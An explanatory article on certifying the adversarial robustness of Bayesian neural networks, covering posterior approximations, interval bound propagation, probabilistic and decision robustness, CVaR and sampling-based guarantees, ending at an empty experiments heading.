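# Certified robustness for Bayesian neural networks: what guarantees exist and how they are computed

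## What is a Bayesian neural network, and what does it mean to certify one?

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas an ordinary network has one fixed number for each weight. Bayesian training gives more probability to weight settings that explain the data better. The prediction for a new input is an average over the networks with these different settings, and disagreement among them is a sign that the model is unsure. Certifying a BNN means proving a limit on how much its predictions can change when someone alters the input within a stated range. Interest in certification comes mostly from safety-critical uses such as aircraft collision avoidance and traffic-sign recognition, where a tiny change to the input can flip the decision of an otherwise accurate network.

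"BNN" can also stand for "binarized neural network". Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) use it this way, for networks in which every neuron holds a single bit and every weight is −1 or 1. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) do the same for a traffic-sign benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Binarized networks have fixed weights and no posterior, so results about them do not transfer to Bayesian neural networks.

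### From prior to prediction

Write $f^w(x)$ for the output of a network with weight vector $w$ on input $x$. Bayesian learning starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights chosen before any data arrive, usually a normal one. The likelihood measures how well a given weight vector explains the training set $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$:

$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid w) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

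For classification, $p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$ is normally the softmax of the network's outputs, the function that turns a list of scores into class probabilities summing to one. For regression it is normally a Gaussian around the output. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(\mathcal{D}\mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}.$$

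To predict at a new point $x^*$, one averages over the posterior. The result is the posterior predictive:

$$p(y^*\mid x^*,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y^*\mid x^*,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw.$$

A user generally wants one answer rather than a distribution. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, derive that answer from a loss function. If every wrong label has the same loss, the best decision is the class with the largest average softmax probability. Under squared error, it is the mean output, $\mathbb{E}[f^w(x^*)]$.

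The posterior predictive averages the networks' outputs, not their weights. For example, if the posterior held just two networks with equal probability, one might give "speed limit" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.4, with a warning sign as the only alternative. The averaged probability of "speed limit" is 0.65, so the BNN predicts it, although the second network alone would predict the warning sign. A BNN can therefore have a proof about its averaged prediction without one about its individual networks, or the reverse.

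### The posterior that somebody actually computes

The denominator of Bayes' rule is an integral over all possible weight vectors, and it has no closed form because the network is non-linear. Practitioners therefore approximate the posterior. Three approximations matter for certification, because the form of the approximation largely determines which proof techniques apply.

Variational inference picks a convenient family of distributions and tunes its parameters until the member $q(w)$ lies as close as possible to the posterior, as measured by a divergence. The commonest choice is the mean-field Gaussian, in which every weight is an independent normal variable:

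$$q(w) = \prod_j \mathcal{N}(w_j \mid \mu_j, \sigma_j^2).$$

The posterior is then specified by two numbers per weight. Independence makes the probability of a box in weight space easy to compute, because it is a product of one-dimensional normal probabilities, but it ignores any correlation between weights. A Gaussian also assigns positive density to every weight vector, however extreme, which causes a problem discussed below.

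Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. It runs a Markov chain, a random walk through weight space that uses equations from mechanics to move quickly. The chain's long-run distribution is the exact posterior, but in practice the chain stops after finitely many steps and produces a finite list of weight vectors.

Monte Carlo dropout multiplies the weights by random zeros and ones. Drawing a network takes little computation because it only requires sampling new zeros and ones. *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) treats the BNN's output as an average over a finite ensemble of ordinary networks, whether the ensemble comes from HMC or dropout.

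Every certificate discussed from here on applies to the computed approximate posterior $q$, not the exact Bayesian posterior. Papers tend to mention this only briefly. Wicker and colleagues, for instance, state that they write $p(w\mid\mathcal{D})$ for whatever distribution HMC or variational inference has produced. If a method proves that at least 95% of the probability in $q$ belongs to robust networks, extending that result to the exact posterior would require a bound on the distance between the two distributions. Variational training does not supply one, because it lowers the divergence but does not determine how much remains. HMC is correct in the limit of infinitely many samples, but this does not bound the error of a particular finite set of samples.

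The choice of approximation can change the certificate a good deal. On a collision-avoidance task, Wicker and colleagues certified a higher average lower bound on the averaged prediction for a network trained with HMC than for one trained with variational inference. Both networks had a single hidden layer of 125 units, but their priors differed (variance 2.5 for HMC and 0.5 for variational inference), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the inference method.

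### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a model give a wrong answer. To reason about such changes one has to fix what the adversary may do. The usual choice is the ε-ball, all points within distance ε of a given input $x^*$:

$$T = \{x : \|x - x^*\|_p \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures distance by the largest change to any single coordinate, so its ball is a box in which each input value can rise or fall by at most ε, independently of the others. One network that Wicker and colleagues certify takes colour images of traffic signs with 2,352 input values, and they allow ε = 2/255, or two brightness steps in either direction. With five possible levels for each value, the box contains up to $5^{2352}$ different images, roughly $10^{1644}$, which is too many to check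 one by one.

An attack searches this set for a point that the network gets wrong, typically by following the gradient of the network's error. Finding one proves that the network is not robust there, but failing to find one is only weak evidence of robustness, because the search is local and the error has many local optima.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) show in *SoundnessBench* that attacks can fail on a network that isn't robust. They trained networks to misclassify a preselected point inside the ε-ball while resisting attacks elsewhere in it, then discarded every case in which a stronger attack could still find a counterexample. This left 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that the attacks had missed. Because these networks were trained to hide counterexamples, we can't infer from them how often a failed attack is misleading on a normally trained network. Feng, Rudner and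 colleagues (2024) give a less artificial warning for BNNs in *Attacking Bayes*. They broke BNNs with fairly unsophisticated attacks, even networks trained with HMC, and found conceptual and experimental errors in earlier work that had called such networks inherently robust.

A certificate is a proof about the entire ball. For an ordinary classifier with true class $y$, it establishes that

$$f_y(x) - f_i(x) > 0 \quad \text{for all } x \in T \text{ and all } i \ne y,$$

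so no attack can succeed within $T$, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to produce such a proof. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if the network is robust whenever the verifier returns "robust", and complete if the verifier returns "robust" whenever the network is robust. By these definitions, an attack that declares the network robust after failing to break it is complete, since it never finds a counterexample where none exists, but it is not sound. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines completeness more strictly, as producing a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time.

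A verifier used for safety must be sound. If it is sound but incomplete, it sometimes answers "don't know", which makes it less useful but no less trustworthy. Such a verifier is incomplete because it reasons about an enlarged set of outputs that is guaranteed to contain all the real ones. If the enlarged set is safe, so is the network; if not, the verifier cannot tell. Complete verifiers work with the exact set of outputs, which takes longer. With a time limit they too resolve only some of the queries, as *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) points out. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark built from six image classifiers trained specifically to be certifiable. The competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, still left 2,994 of 60,000 queries undecided with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, including 14.33% of those on the worst of the six networks.

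In practice, bugs and floating-point rounding can make a verifier's guarantees wrong. Zhou and colleagues report that Marabou's results in the 2023 competition listed 100% of a benchmark as verified, but were later found to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. The scores alone did not expose the error because no other participant could produce a counterexample. Rounding matters because it can make a result depend on the order of operations. In double precision, with rounding towards minus infinity, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes with such differences in the machine running them, and all the verifiers they tested failed to bound the outputs of the deployed versions. A sound verifier's guarantee therefore applies to the network as a mathematical function and may not hold for the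 deployed version. The same is true of certificates for BNNs.

### Interval bounds when the weights are fixed

The simplest sound method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper limit for every quantity through the network, layer by layer. Take one neuron with fixed weights,

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b), \qquad a \in [0.4, 0.6],\quad b \in [0.1, 0.3],$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. The weight on $a$ is positive, so the smallest value uses the smallest $a$; the weight on $b$ is negative, so it uses the largest $b$. This gives $2(0.4) - 0.3 = 0.5$. The largest value is $2(0.6) - 0.1 = 1.1$. The value before the ReLU therefore lies in $[0.5, 1.1]$, and since ReLU never decreases, so does $y$. For a whole layer the recipe is the same: positive weights take the limit on the same side, negative weights the opposite one.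 The cost is not much more than that of running the network twice.

The interval is exact for this single neuron, but with more layers it usually is not. For example, a second neuron, $y' = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a + b)$, has range $[0.9, 1.5]$. If the network outputs $y' - y$, the true output is $2b$, which lies in $[0.2, 0.6]$, because both neurons are always active here. IBP subtracts the two intervals without accounting for the neurons sharing the same $a$ and $b$, and gets $[-0.2, 1.0]$. It therefore fails to prove that the output stays positive, even though it does. IBP is still sound, because its interval contains every true output, but it is incomplete, because it can fail to prove a property that holds.

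The two standard remedies are linear bound propagation (LBP) and branch and bound. LBP propagates linear functions of the input instead of plain numbers. This keeps some of the shared dependence and usually gives tighter bounds, but it takes more computation. Branch and bound splits the input set into pieces and treats each separately. In the example, splitting the range of $a$ into four equal parts raises the lower limit on every piece to 0.1, which is enough for the proof. But in a network with thousands of inputs, the number of pieces can become unmanageably large.

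### What breaks when the weights vary

In the neuron above, $2a$ was linear because the factor 2 was a known number. In a BNN, that factor is a random variable $w$, so the neuron computes $w \cdot a$, a product of two unknowns. The same happens in every later layer, because each uncertain weight multiplies the output of a neuron that already depends on earlier uncertain weights.

Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, say these products are why one leading family of complete verifiers does not carry over. Those verifiers encode the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and such a program cannot directly express products of unknowns. Their smallest example, $f_w(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x))$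 with the input fixed at $x = 1$ and the output required to be at most 1, shows the difficulty even without an adversary. Weight pairs fail when $w_1 > 0$ and $w_1 w_2 > 1$, so a hyperbola separates good weights from bad ones, and linear constraints can only approximate it. Checking robustness for even one fixed weight vector is already NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Developers of mainstream tools have had little reason to address this, since none of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list is a Bayesian network, although one entrant, NNV, does handle perturbed weights.

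A Gaussian weight can take any real value, so an interval that covers every possible $w$ is infinitely wide, and so is the resulting interval for the output. Such intervals can't prove a property for all weights at once, and most properties of interest fail for some weight vectors with positive density anyway. The claim therefore has to be about a share of the posterior probability, or about an average over the posterior. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) draws weight vectors one at a time. Each draw turns the BNN into an ordinary network that an existing verifier can check, but the resulting estimate holds only with a chosen confidence. Wicker and colleagues instead let each weight range over a finite interval and bound the products of weights and activations directly. Their bounds hold with certainty, but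 they must also account for the probability outside the intervals.

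## Which guarantees can be stated, and how do they differ?

Guarantees about the share of robust networks and about the averaged prediction both need an input set $T$, usually the ε-ball, and a safe output set $S$. Wicker and colleagues allow any $S$ defined by a list of linear inequalities. In regression, $S$ might contain every output within a tolerated distance of the measured value. In classification, it usually contains the outputs that rank the true class $c$ highest, which takes one inequality, $y_c - y_i \ge 0$, for each other class $i$.

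Batten and colleagues use a single inequality, so each of their proofs compares the true class with one rival. Combining these proofs gives a weaker guarantee as the number of classes grows. In digit recognition, for example, nine proofs might each show that 99% of the posterior probability belongs to networks that are robust against one rival digit. Together they establish only 91% for robustness against all nine, because a different 1% might fail against each rival.

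### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability that a sampled network maps every point of $T$ into $S$:

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S) = \Pr_{w \sim q}\big(\forall x \in T:\ f^w(x) \in S\big).$$

The condition "for all $x$ in $T$" is inside the probability, so a network is drawn first and then tested on every input in $T$, and a single bad input disqualifies it. Equivalently, $P_{\text{safe}}$ is the posterior probability of the set of safe weights, meaning all weight vectors whose networks pass this test.

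In the two-weight network from the previous section, $f_w(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x))$, the only input is again $x = 1$ and outputs up to 1 are safe. If the weights are independent standard normal variables, a sampled network fails with probability about 0.052, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is about 0.948.

Nobody can compute the safe set exactly for realistic networks, so methods bound its probability from above and below. Suppose the posterior consists of 100 equally likely networks, as HMC might produce, and a verifier proves 97 of them robust, finds counterexamples for two and can't decide the last one. Then $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at least 0.97 because of the 97 proofs, and at most 0.98 because of the two counterexamples.

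Cardelli and colleagues use two related definitions. In one, a network fails if its softmax output somewhere in $T$ differs by more than a threshold δ from its output at the original input $x^*$. The safe set therefore depends on the sampled network, and a network that misclassifies $x^*$ still counts as robust if its output stays within δ throughout $T$. In the other, failure is a change of label, but the label is drawn at random according to the softmax probabilities. If two classes are nearly tied at $x^*$, the draws will often disagree, and the probability of safety is low even if no perturbation changes the softmax output much. Neither definition therefore gives values comparable with a $P_{\text{safe}}$ for "the true class ranks highest".

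### Decision robustness

Decision robustness concerns the one answer $\hat y(x)$ that the BNN gives after averaging:

$$\forall x \in T:\ \hat y(x) \in S.$$

Here "for all $x$ in $T$" applies to the average over networks. The networks' outputs are averaged at each input, and the adversary then picks the input where that average is worst. The property either holds or doesn't, so the result is a yes or no rather than a proportion of networks.

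Write $\sigma_i$ for the softmax probability of class $i$. Under 0–1 loss, which counts all wrong labels equally, decision robustness requires

$$\arg\max_i\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[\sigma_i(f^w(x))\big] = c \quad \text{for all } x \in T.$$

Under squared loss, the mean output $\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[f^w(x)]$ must stay within the tolerated range. In the two-weight example, this mean is $1/(2\pi)$, about 0.16, well below 1.

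Checking a BNN's prediction requires applying softmax to each network's scores before averaging. A single network can be checked using its raw scores, since softmax preserves their ranking, but averaging raw scores across networks can give a different prediction from the BNN's. Suppose there are two classes and three equally likely networks. The true class's score is 10 points above its rival's in one network and 2 points below in each of the other two. The average lead is +2, so averaging raw scores would select the true class. But the softmax probabilities of the true class are about 1.00, 0.12 and 0.12, which average 0.41, so the BNN selects the rival.

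Unequal losses also change the property to be certified. Suppose a diagnostic system's loss for wrongly declaring someone healthy is nine times its loss for wrongly declaring them ill. The best decision is "healthy" only if its averaged probability exceeds 0.9, so a certificate for that decision must prove that the probability exceeds 0.9, rather than 0.5, throughout $T$. Wicker and colleagues extend their method to this rule and to absolute error, where the best decision is the median of the predictive distribution.

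To prove decision robustness, one computes a lower and an upper bound on each averaged output over $T$:

$$D^L_i \le \min_{x \in T} \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_i(f^w(x))\big], \qquad D^U_i \ge \max_{x \in T} \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_i(f^w(x))\big].$$

If $D^L_c$ exceeds $D^U_i$ for every other class $i$, the decision is robust. This test can fail to certify a robust decision even when the bounds are exact, because class $c$'s minimum and another class's maximum may occur at different inputs. For example, suppose the averaged probabilities are (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) at one input and (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) at another. The first class has the highest probability at both inputs, but its minimum of 0.45 is below the second class's maximum of 0.48.

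Adams and colleagues bound the same averages but call a BNN robust if its decision at every point of $T$ is within a threshold γ of its decision at $x^*$. This certifies that the prediction is stable, though it may still be incorrect.

Papers do not name these guarantees consistently. Adams and colleagues call their property "adversarial robustness", which Batten and colleagues list as a synonym for $P_{\text{safe}}$. Batten and colleagues present an influential duality method by Berrada and colleagues as a way to bound $P_{\text{safe}}$, whereas Adams and colleagues compare its bounds directly with their own bounds on the averaged prediction. Wicker and colleagues also place the method under decision robustness, which is probably correct.

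### Neither property implies the other

Consider a BNN with two classes and three equally likely networks, and let $T$ contain three inputs. Each network recognises the true class at two of them and misses it at the third:

| Probability of the true class | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Network B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Network C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
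| Average | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The networks' average output is 0.7 at every input, so the decision is robust. But each network misclassifies at least one input, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0. The averaged decision is still correct because the networks don't all err at the same input.

Suppose that 60% of the networks give the true class a probability of 0.51 at every input in $T$, and the other 40% give it 0.01. $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.6, because only the first group is right at every input. The average probability of the true class is $0.6 \times 0.51 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.31$, so the BNN gives the wrong answer at every input. The average falls below 0.5 because the networks that are wrong are much more confident than the networks that are right.

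### What a bound on P_safe does imply

A link exists if $S$ demands some confidence as well as the right ranking. Let $g_w(x)$ be the probability that network $w$ gives to the true class, let $S$ require that this is at least $t$, and suppose that $P_{\text{safe}} \ge \eta$. At any fixed $x$ in $T$, networks with a total probability of at least η give the true class at least $t$. The remaining networks cannot give it less than zero. Hence

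$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}[g_w(x)] \ \ge\ \eta \cdot t + (1-\eta)\cdot 0 \ =\ \eta t,$$

and since $x$ was arbitrary, this holds throughout $T$. The bound is nearly exact in the 60/40 example, where $\eta t$ is 0.306 and the true average is 0.31.

If a class has an average probability above one half, it is the predicted class, however many classes there are. So $P_{\text{safe}} \ge \eta$ is enough to guarantee the prediction if $t > 1/(2\eta)$. This threshold is about 0.51 for η = 0.98 and about 0.71 for η = 0.7. If η is one half or below, no $t$ satisfies the condition, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

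In the collision-avoidance study, Wicker and colleagues count a region of the input space as safe if $P_{\text{safe}}$ exceeds 0.98, where $S$ only requires that the correct turn advisory ranks highest. This doesn't prove that the correct advisory also ranks highest in the averaged prediction. Suppose 98% of the networks gave the correct advisory a probability of 0.505 and one rival the rest, while the other 2% gave the rival a probability of 1. The correct advisory would then average 0.495 and the rival 0.505. If $S$ had required a probability of at least 0.52 for the correct advisory, its average would have stayed above 0.5, since $0.98 \times 0.52$ is about 0.51.

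Regression has no such inequality, because its outputs are unbounded. If 99% of the networks output 0 and the rest output 1,000, then $P_{\text{safe}}$ for the range from −1 to 1 is 0.99, but the mean is 10. Only $P_{\text{safe}} = 1$ guarantees a safe mean. If the system uses the median of the networks' outputs instead, any $P_{\text{safe}}$ above one half is enough, because more than half of the posterior probability then lies in the safe range at every input. A median (or, for classification, a majority vote) may therefore be easier to certify than a mean for people who want to combine a guarantee about individual networks with one about the decision.

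### Bounds that hold with certainty and bounds that hold with confidence

Bounds also differ in how sure one can be of them. A sound bound is certain for the stated posterior, whereas a statistical bound, such as one from the sampled networks of Cardelli and colleagues, may be wrong. They choose the number of samples so that their estimate $\hat p$ of a robustness probability $p$ satisfies

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| > \theta\big) \le \gamma$$

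for an error θ and a failure probability γ fixed in advance.

A statement such as "$P_{\text{safe}}$ is at least 0.95, with 99% confidence" contains two unrelated probabilities. The 0.95 is a share of the posterior, while the 99% means that if one repeated the whole sampling procedure many times, at most 1% of the runs would produce a false statement. Certifying 10,000 images at 99% confidence each can therefore produce up to 100 false certificates on average, with no way to tell which ones are false.

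A bound can hold with certainty even when random sampling is used to compute it. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) develops a sound lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ that uses randomly drawn weight vectors only to decide where to place boxes in weight space. An unlucky draw makes the bound lower, but it still holds. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) misleadingly lists this work among methods with probabilistic guarantees.

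Bounds that are certain to hold may be loose, sometimes little better than "between 0 and 1", which is true of every probability. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that their bounds need not converge to the true value, however many boxes they use, because bound propagation enlarges the set of possible outputs. A sampled estimate does converge if the verifier can decide every sampled network. When the posterior contains a finite list of networks, as in the example with 100, there is no need to choose between certainty and convergence, because one can check them all.

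### Random inputs and conditional value at risk

So far the adversary could choose any input in $T$. Some authors instead draw the inputs at random, which answers a different question: how often things go wrong under ordinary disturbances. Zhang and colleagues sample both an input and a weight vector, run the network, and score the output by

$$h = \max_{i \ne c} y_i - y_c,$$

the highest probability among the wrong classes minus that of the true class. The score runs from −1 for a confident correct answer to 1 for a confident mistake.

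They object to judging a BNN by the average score, since an average can hide rare disasters. For a handwritten-digit classifier under rotation, they found a separate cluster of scores between about 0.25 and 0.75, which are confident errors. Their remedy is conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. At level α, it is the mean of the worst α share of outcomes. Formally, if $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the score,

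$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha = \inf\{z : F(z) \ge 1-\alpha\}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[h \mid h > \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big].$$

CVaR is the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes, and the value at risk (VaR) marks where that fraction begins. Suppose that eight of ten equally likely outcomes score −0.9 and the other two, which are mistakes, score 0.6. The average over all ten is −0.6, which looks fine, but the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.6 because it averages only the two mistakes. At α = 1, CVaR equals the ordinary average.

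CVaR averages the worst fraction α of sampled outcomes, which doesn't guarantee robustness against an adversary. Cardelli and colleagues point out that adversarial examples often occupy a negligible part of the input space. If one sampled outcome in a million is a confident mistake, the CVaR at α = 0.25 changes by at most 0.000008, yet an attacker who can search for such an input will use it every time. As α approaches zero, the CVaR of a continuous network approaches the worst case if the sampling can reach all of $T$, but this is the worst case over the weights as well as the inputs. The error margin that Zhang and colleagues prove for their estimate also grows in proportion to 1/α, so the guarantee becomes vacuous long before α reaches that limit.

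### Certified radii

All these properties hold or fail for a fixed ε, but it is often more useful to know how large a perturbation the BNN tolerates. Wicker and colleagues (2023) compute two numbers per input to measure this. The maximum robust radius is the largest ε at which they can certify that $P_{\text{safe}}$ exceeds a threshold $\tau_{\text{safe}}$. The minimum unrobust radius is the smallest ε at which they can certify that $P_{\text{safe}}$ is below a threshold $\tau_{\text{unsafe}}$. To find the robust radius, they start at ε = 0 and increase it in steps of 0.01 until the proof fails, and to find the unrobust radius, they start at 0.5 and work downwards.

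A larger ε only adds to the adversary's options, so the true $P_{\text{safe}}$ cannot increase with ε. If the two thresholds are equal, $P_{\text{safe}}$ must cross that value between the two radii, and the gap between the radii measures how loose the bounds are. If the thresholds differ, such as 0.98 and 0.05, part of the gap would remain even with exact bounds, because at some values of ε a BNN is neither safe nor unsafe by those standards.

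Wicker and colleagues set both thresholds to 0.7 for two regression tasks, using networks with one hidden layer of 100 units. For concrete strength, they report typical radii of 0.03 (robust) and 0.06 (unrobust). For power plant output, the robust radius is roughly 0.18 and the unrobust radius is below 0.32. They write that the concrete network is more robust, although its radii are smaller. A more serious doubt, discussed below, is whether their formula can certify 0.7 for a network of this size with the settings they give, so these figures are best read as an illustration of the two radii.

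A radius means little without the property it refers to. In the two-weight example, if the input varies within ε of 1, the mean output stays at or below 1 until ε reaches $2\pi - 1$, about 5.3, but $P_{\text{safe}}$ drops below 0.9 at an ε of about 0.93. The two properties therefore give the same BNN radii that differ by a factor of more than five.

### Choosing a guarantee

For a system that acts on the averaged prediction, decision robustness is the right guarantee. Wicker and colleagues recommend it for proving correctness, and Adams and colleagues criticise $P_{\text{safe}}$ as not directly related to attacks on the BNN's decision. However, a deployed system with a Gaussian posterior can't compute the exact average, so it averages perhaps 30 sampled networks instead. If the exact average for the true class is 0.7 at some input, the chance that 30 fresh draws average 0.5 or less could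 be up to 9% by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. If the system keeps using the same 30 networks, it is better to treat those 30 as the posterior and certify their average.

$P_{\text{safe}}$ suits a system that draws a single network per prediction. If the adversary can see the drawn network before choosing the input, $P_{\text{safe}}$ is exactly the probability that no attack within $T$ can succeed. If the adversary has to choose first, the relevant quantity is

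$$\min_{x \in T}\ \Pr_{w \sim q}\big(f^w(x) \in S\big),$$

with the quantifier outside the probability. It is never smaller than $P_{\text{safe}}$ and can be much larger. In the example with three networks it is 2/3, because whichever input the adversary picks, two of the three networks get it right, although $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0. A certificate for $P_{\text{safe}}$ is therefore valid in both situations, but it may undersell a system that draws a fresh network each time and keeps the draw secret.

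CVaR is suitable when the disturbances come from weather, sensors or lighting and nobody is searching for the worst one.

| Guarantee | Order of quantifiers | Certainty | Who computes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic robustness, $P_{\text{safe}}$ | Draw a network, then require safety at every input in $T$ | Sound | Wicker and colleagues (2020) and Batten and colleagues, lower bounds; Wicker and colleagues (2023), lower and upper bounds |
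| Probability that some input in $T$ changes the softmax output or label | Draw a network, then look for one bad input in $T$ | Statistical | Cardelli and colleagues |
| Decision robustness | At every input in $T$, average over the networks | Sound | Wicker and colleagues (2023); Adams and colleagues; Berrada and colleagues, for weights of bounded range |
| CVaR at level α | Draw inputs and networks together, then average the worst α share | Statistical | Zhang and colleagues |
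| Certified radii | Largest ε with $P_{\text{safe}}$ provably above a threshold, smallest ε with it provably below | Sound | Wicker and colleagues (2023) |

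## What can be guaranteed by sampling networks from the posterior?

Cardelli and colleagues estimate a robustness probability from a sample of networks, much as a pollster estimates a vote share from a sample of voters. They repeat three steps:

1. Draw a weight vector $w_i$ from the posterior.
2. Run a verifier, or an attack, on the network $f^{w_i}$ over the whole input set $T$.
3. Record $Z_i = 1$ if the network is safe and $Z_i = 0$ if it isn't.

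After $n$ draws, the estimate is the share of safe networks, $\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i Z_i$. Their two definitions of robustness, written as probabilities of safety, are

$$p_1 = \Pr\big(\forall x \in T:\ \|\sigma(f^w(x)) - \sigma(f^w(x^*))\| \le \delta\big), \qquad p_2 = \Pr\big(\forall x \in T:\ m(x) = m(x^*)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the vector of softmax probabilities and $m$ is the randomly drawn label. For $p_1$, the verifier looks for the input whose softmax output lies furthest from the output at $x^*$. For $p_2$, the procedure first draws a label for $x^*$, and the verifier then looks for the input at which the network gives that label the lowest probability. In a side experiment, $p_2$ behaved roughly like $p_1$ with δ set to the change in output that produces a misclassification.

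The procedure also works for other properties. If step 3 records whether the true class ranks highest throughout $T$, then $\hat p$ estimates $P_{\text{safe}}$.

### How many networks it takes

Each network contributes a single 0 or 1, so the sampling error follows from standard results about coin flips. A Chernoff bound (here the same as Hoeffding's inequality) shows that $\hat p$ lies within θ of the true probability, except with probability γ, if

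$$n > \frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2\theta^2}.$$

At 99% confidence (γ = 0.01), an error of θ = 0.05 requires 1,060 networks, and θ = 0.01 requires 26,492. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra networks than reducing the error, because the number of networks depends on γ only through a logarithm. To make the estimates for 10,000 images all correct at once with 99% confidence, it is enough to set γ to one in a million for each image. At θ = 0.05, this requires 2,902 networks, and the same networks can be used for every image.

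The number of draws required does not depend on the number of weights, although checking each drawn network may take far longer when the network is larger.

The formula requires more networks than necessary when nearly all of them are safe, which is the case that matters most for a certificate. Suppose all 1,000 sampled networks are safe. If the true probability were $p$, this would happen with probability $p^{1000}$, which is at most 1% when $p$ is at most $0.01^{1/1000} \approx 0.995$. So the one-sided 99% lower limit on $P_{\text{safe}}$ is about 0.995, whereas the Chernoff bound with a similar number of networks gives only 0.95. By the same reasoning, if all the sampled networks are safe, 90 are enough to establish a lower limit of 0.95, and 459 are enough for 0.99. If only 990 of 1,000 networks are safe, the limit is about 0.98.

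Cardelli and colleagues exploit this with a sequential scheme. After each draw they compute a confidence interval $[a, b]$ for the probability and put it into a bound due to Massart, which requires fewer samples when the probability is close to 0 or 1. For $a > 1/2$ the condition is

$$n > \frac{2}{9\theta^2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{\gamma-\alpha}\right)\big(3(1-a)+\theta\big)\big(3a+\theta\big),$$

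where α is the part of γ that they reserve for the interval being wrong. Sampling stops once $n$ satisfies either this condition or the Chernoff bound. In their experiments θ and γ are both 0.075 and α is 0.05. The Chernoff bound then requires 292 networks, but 181 are enough if the interval lies above 0.9. If every network is safe, the scheme stops after fewer than 100 draws with an exact binomial interval.

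The settings are fairly loose, so an estimate of 1.00 from this scheme only establishes that the probability is at least 0.925, with 92.5% confidence. The argument as presented also has a gap, because a confidence interval for a fixed sample size need not keep its coverage when one recomputes it after every draw and uses the result to decide when to stop. A user can avoid this problem by computing the interval from a pilot batch, using it to choose $n$, and then estimating the probability from $n$ fresh networks.

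All these formulas assume independent draws. Independent draws are easy to get with variational inference and dropout, but successive states of an HMC chain are correlated. One can instead draw at random from a stored list of HMC samples, but the guarantee then applies only to that list.

### Undecided networks and failed attacks

Step 3 assumes that we can determine whether each sampled network is safe. An incomplete verifier sometimes can't determine this, and an attack can never prove that a network is safe, so the estimate may be biased no matter how many networks we sample.

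With a sound but incomplete verifier, one should record undecided networks as unsafe. The share of networks proved safe then estimates a number that is at most $P_{\text{safe}}$, so its lower confidence limit is also a valid lower limit for $P_{\text{safe}}$. An attack may miss counterexamples, so the share of networks that survive it estimates a number that is at least $P_{\text{safe}}$. This gives an upper limit, which can show that a BNN is vulnerable but can't certify that it is robust.

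Running both a verifier and an attack on the sampled networks gives an interval for $P_{\text{safe}}$. Suppose that out of 1,000 networks, the verifier proves 940 safe, the attack finds counterexamples for 20, and 40 remain undecided. The 940 proofs give a lower limit of about 0.92, and the 20 counterexamples give an upper limit of about 0.99. Both limits hold together with 99% confidence. Drawing more networks would reduce the sampling error, but about 4% of the networks would still be undecided.

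The same sample can also support a guarantee about the averaged prediction. Let $g_w(x)$ again be the probability that network $w$ gives to the true class. If a verifier can compute a lower limit on $g_w$ over $T$ for each sampled network, one can average these limits, because

$$\min_{x \in T}\ \mathbb{E}_w\big[g_w(x)\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_w\Big[\min_{x \in T} g_w(x)\Big].$$

With 1,060 networks, the one-sided sampling error at 99% confidence is 0.047. If the limits average 0.60, the BNN gives the true class a probability of at least 0.55 throughout $T$, so its decision is robust. But the inequality lets the adversary pick a different input for each network, so the right-hand side can be far below the true minimum. In the earlier example with three networks, the right-hand side is 0.3 and the true minimum is 0.7. Directly verifying the average of a fixed list of networks avoids this gap,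 but the verifier must then handle all the networks at once.

### Experiments on digits and traffic signs

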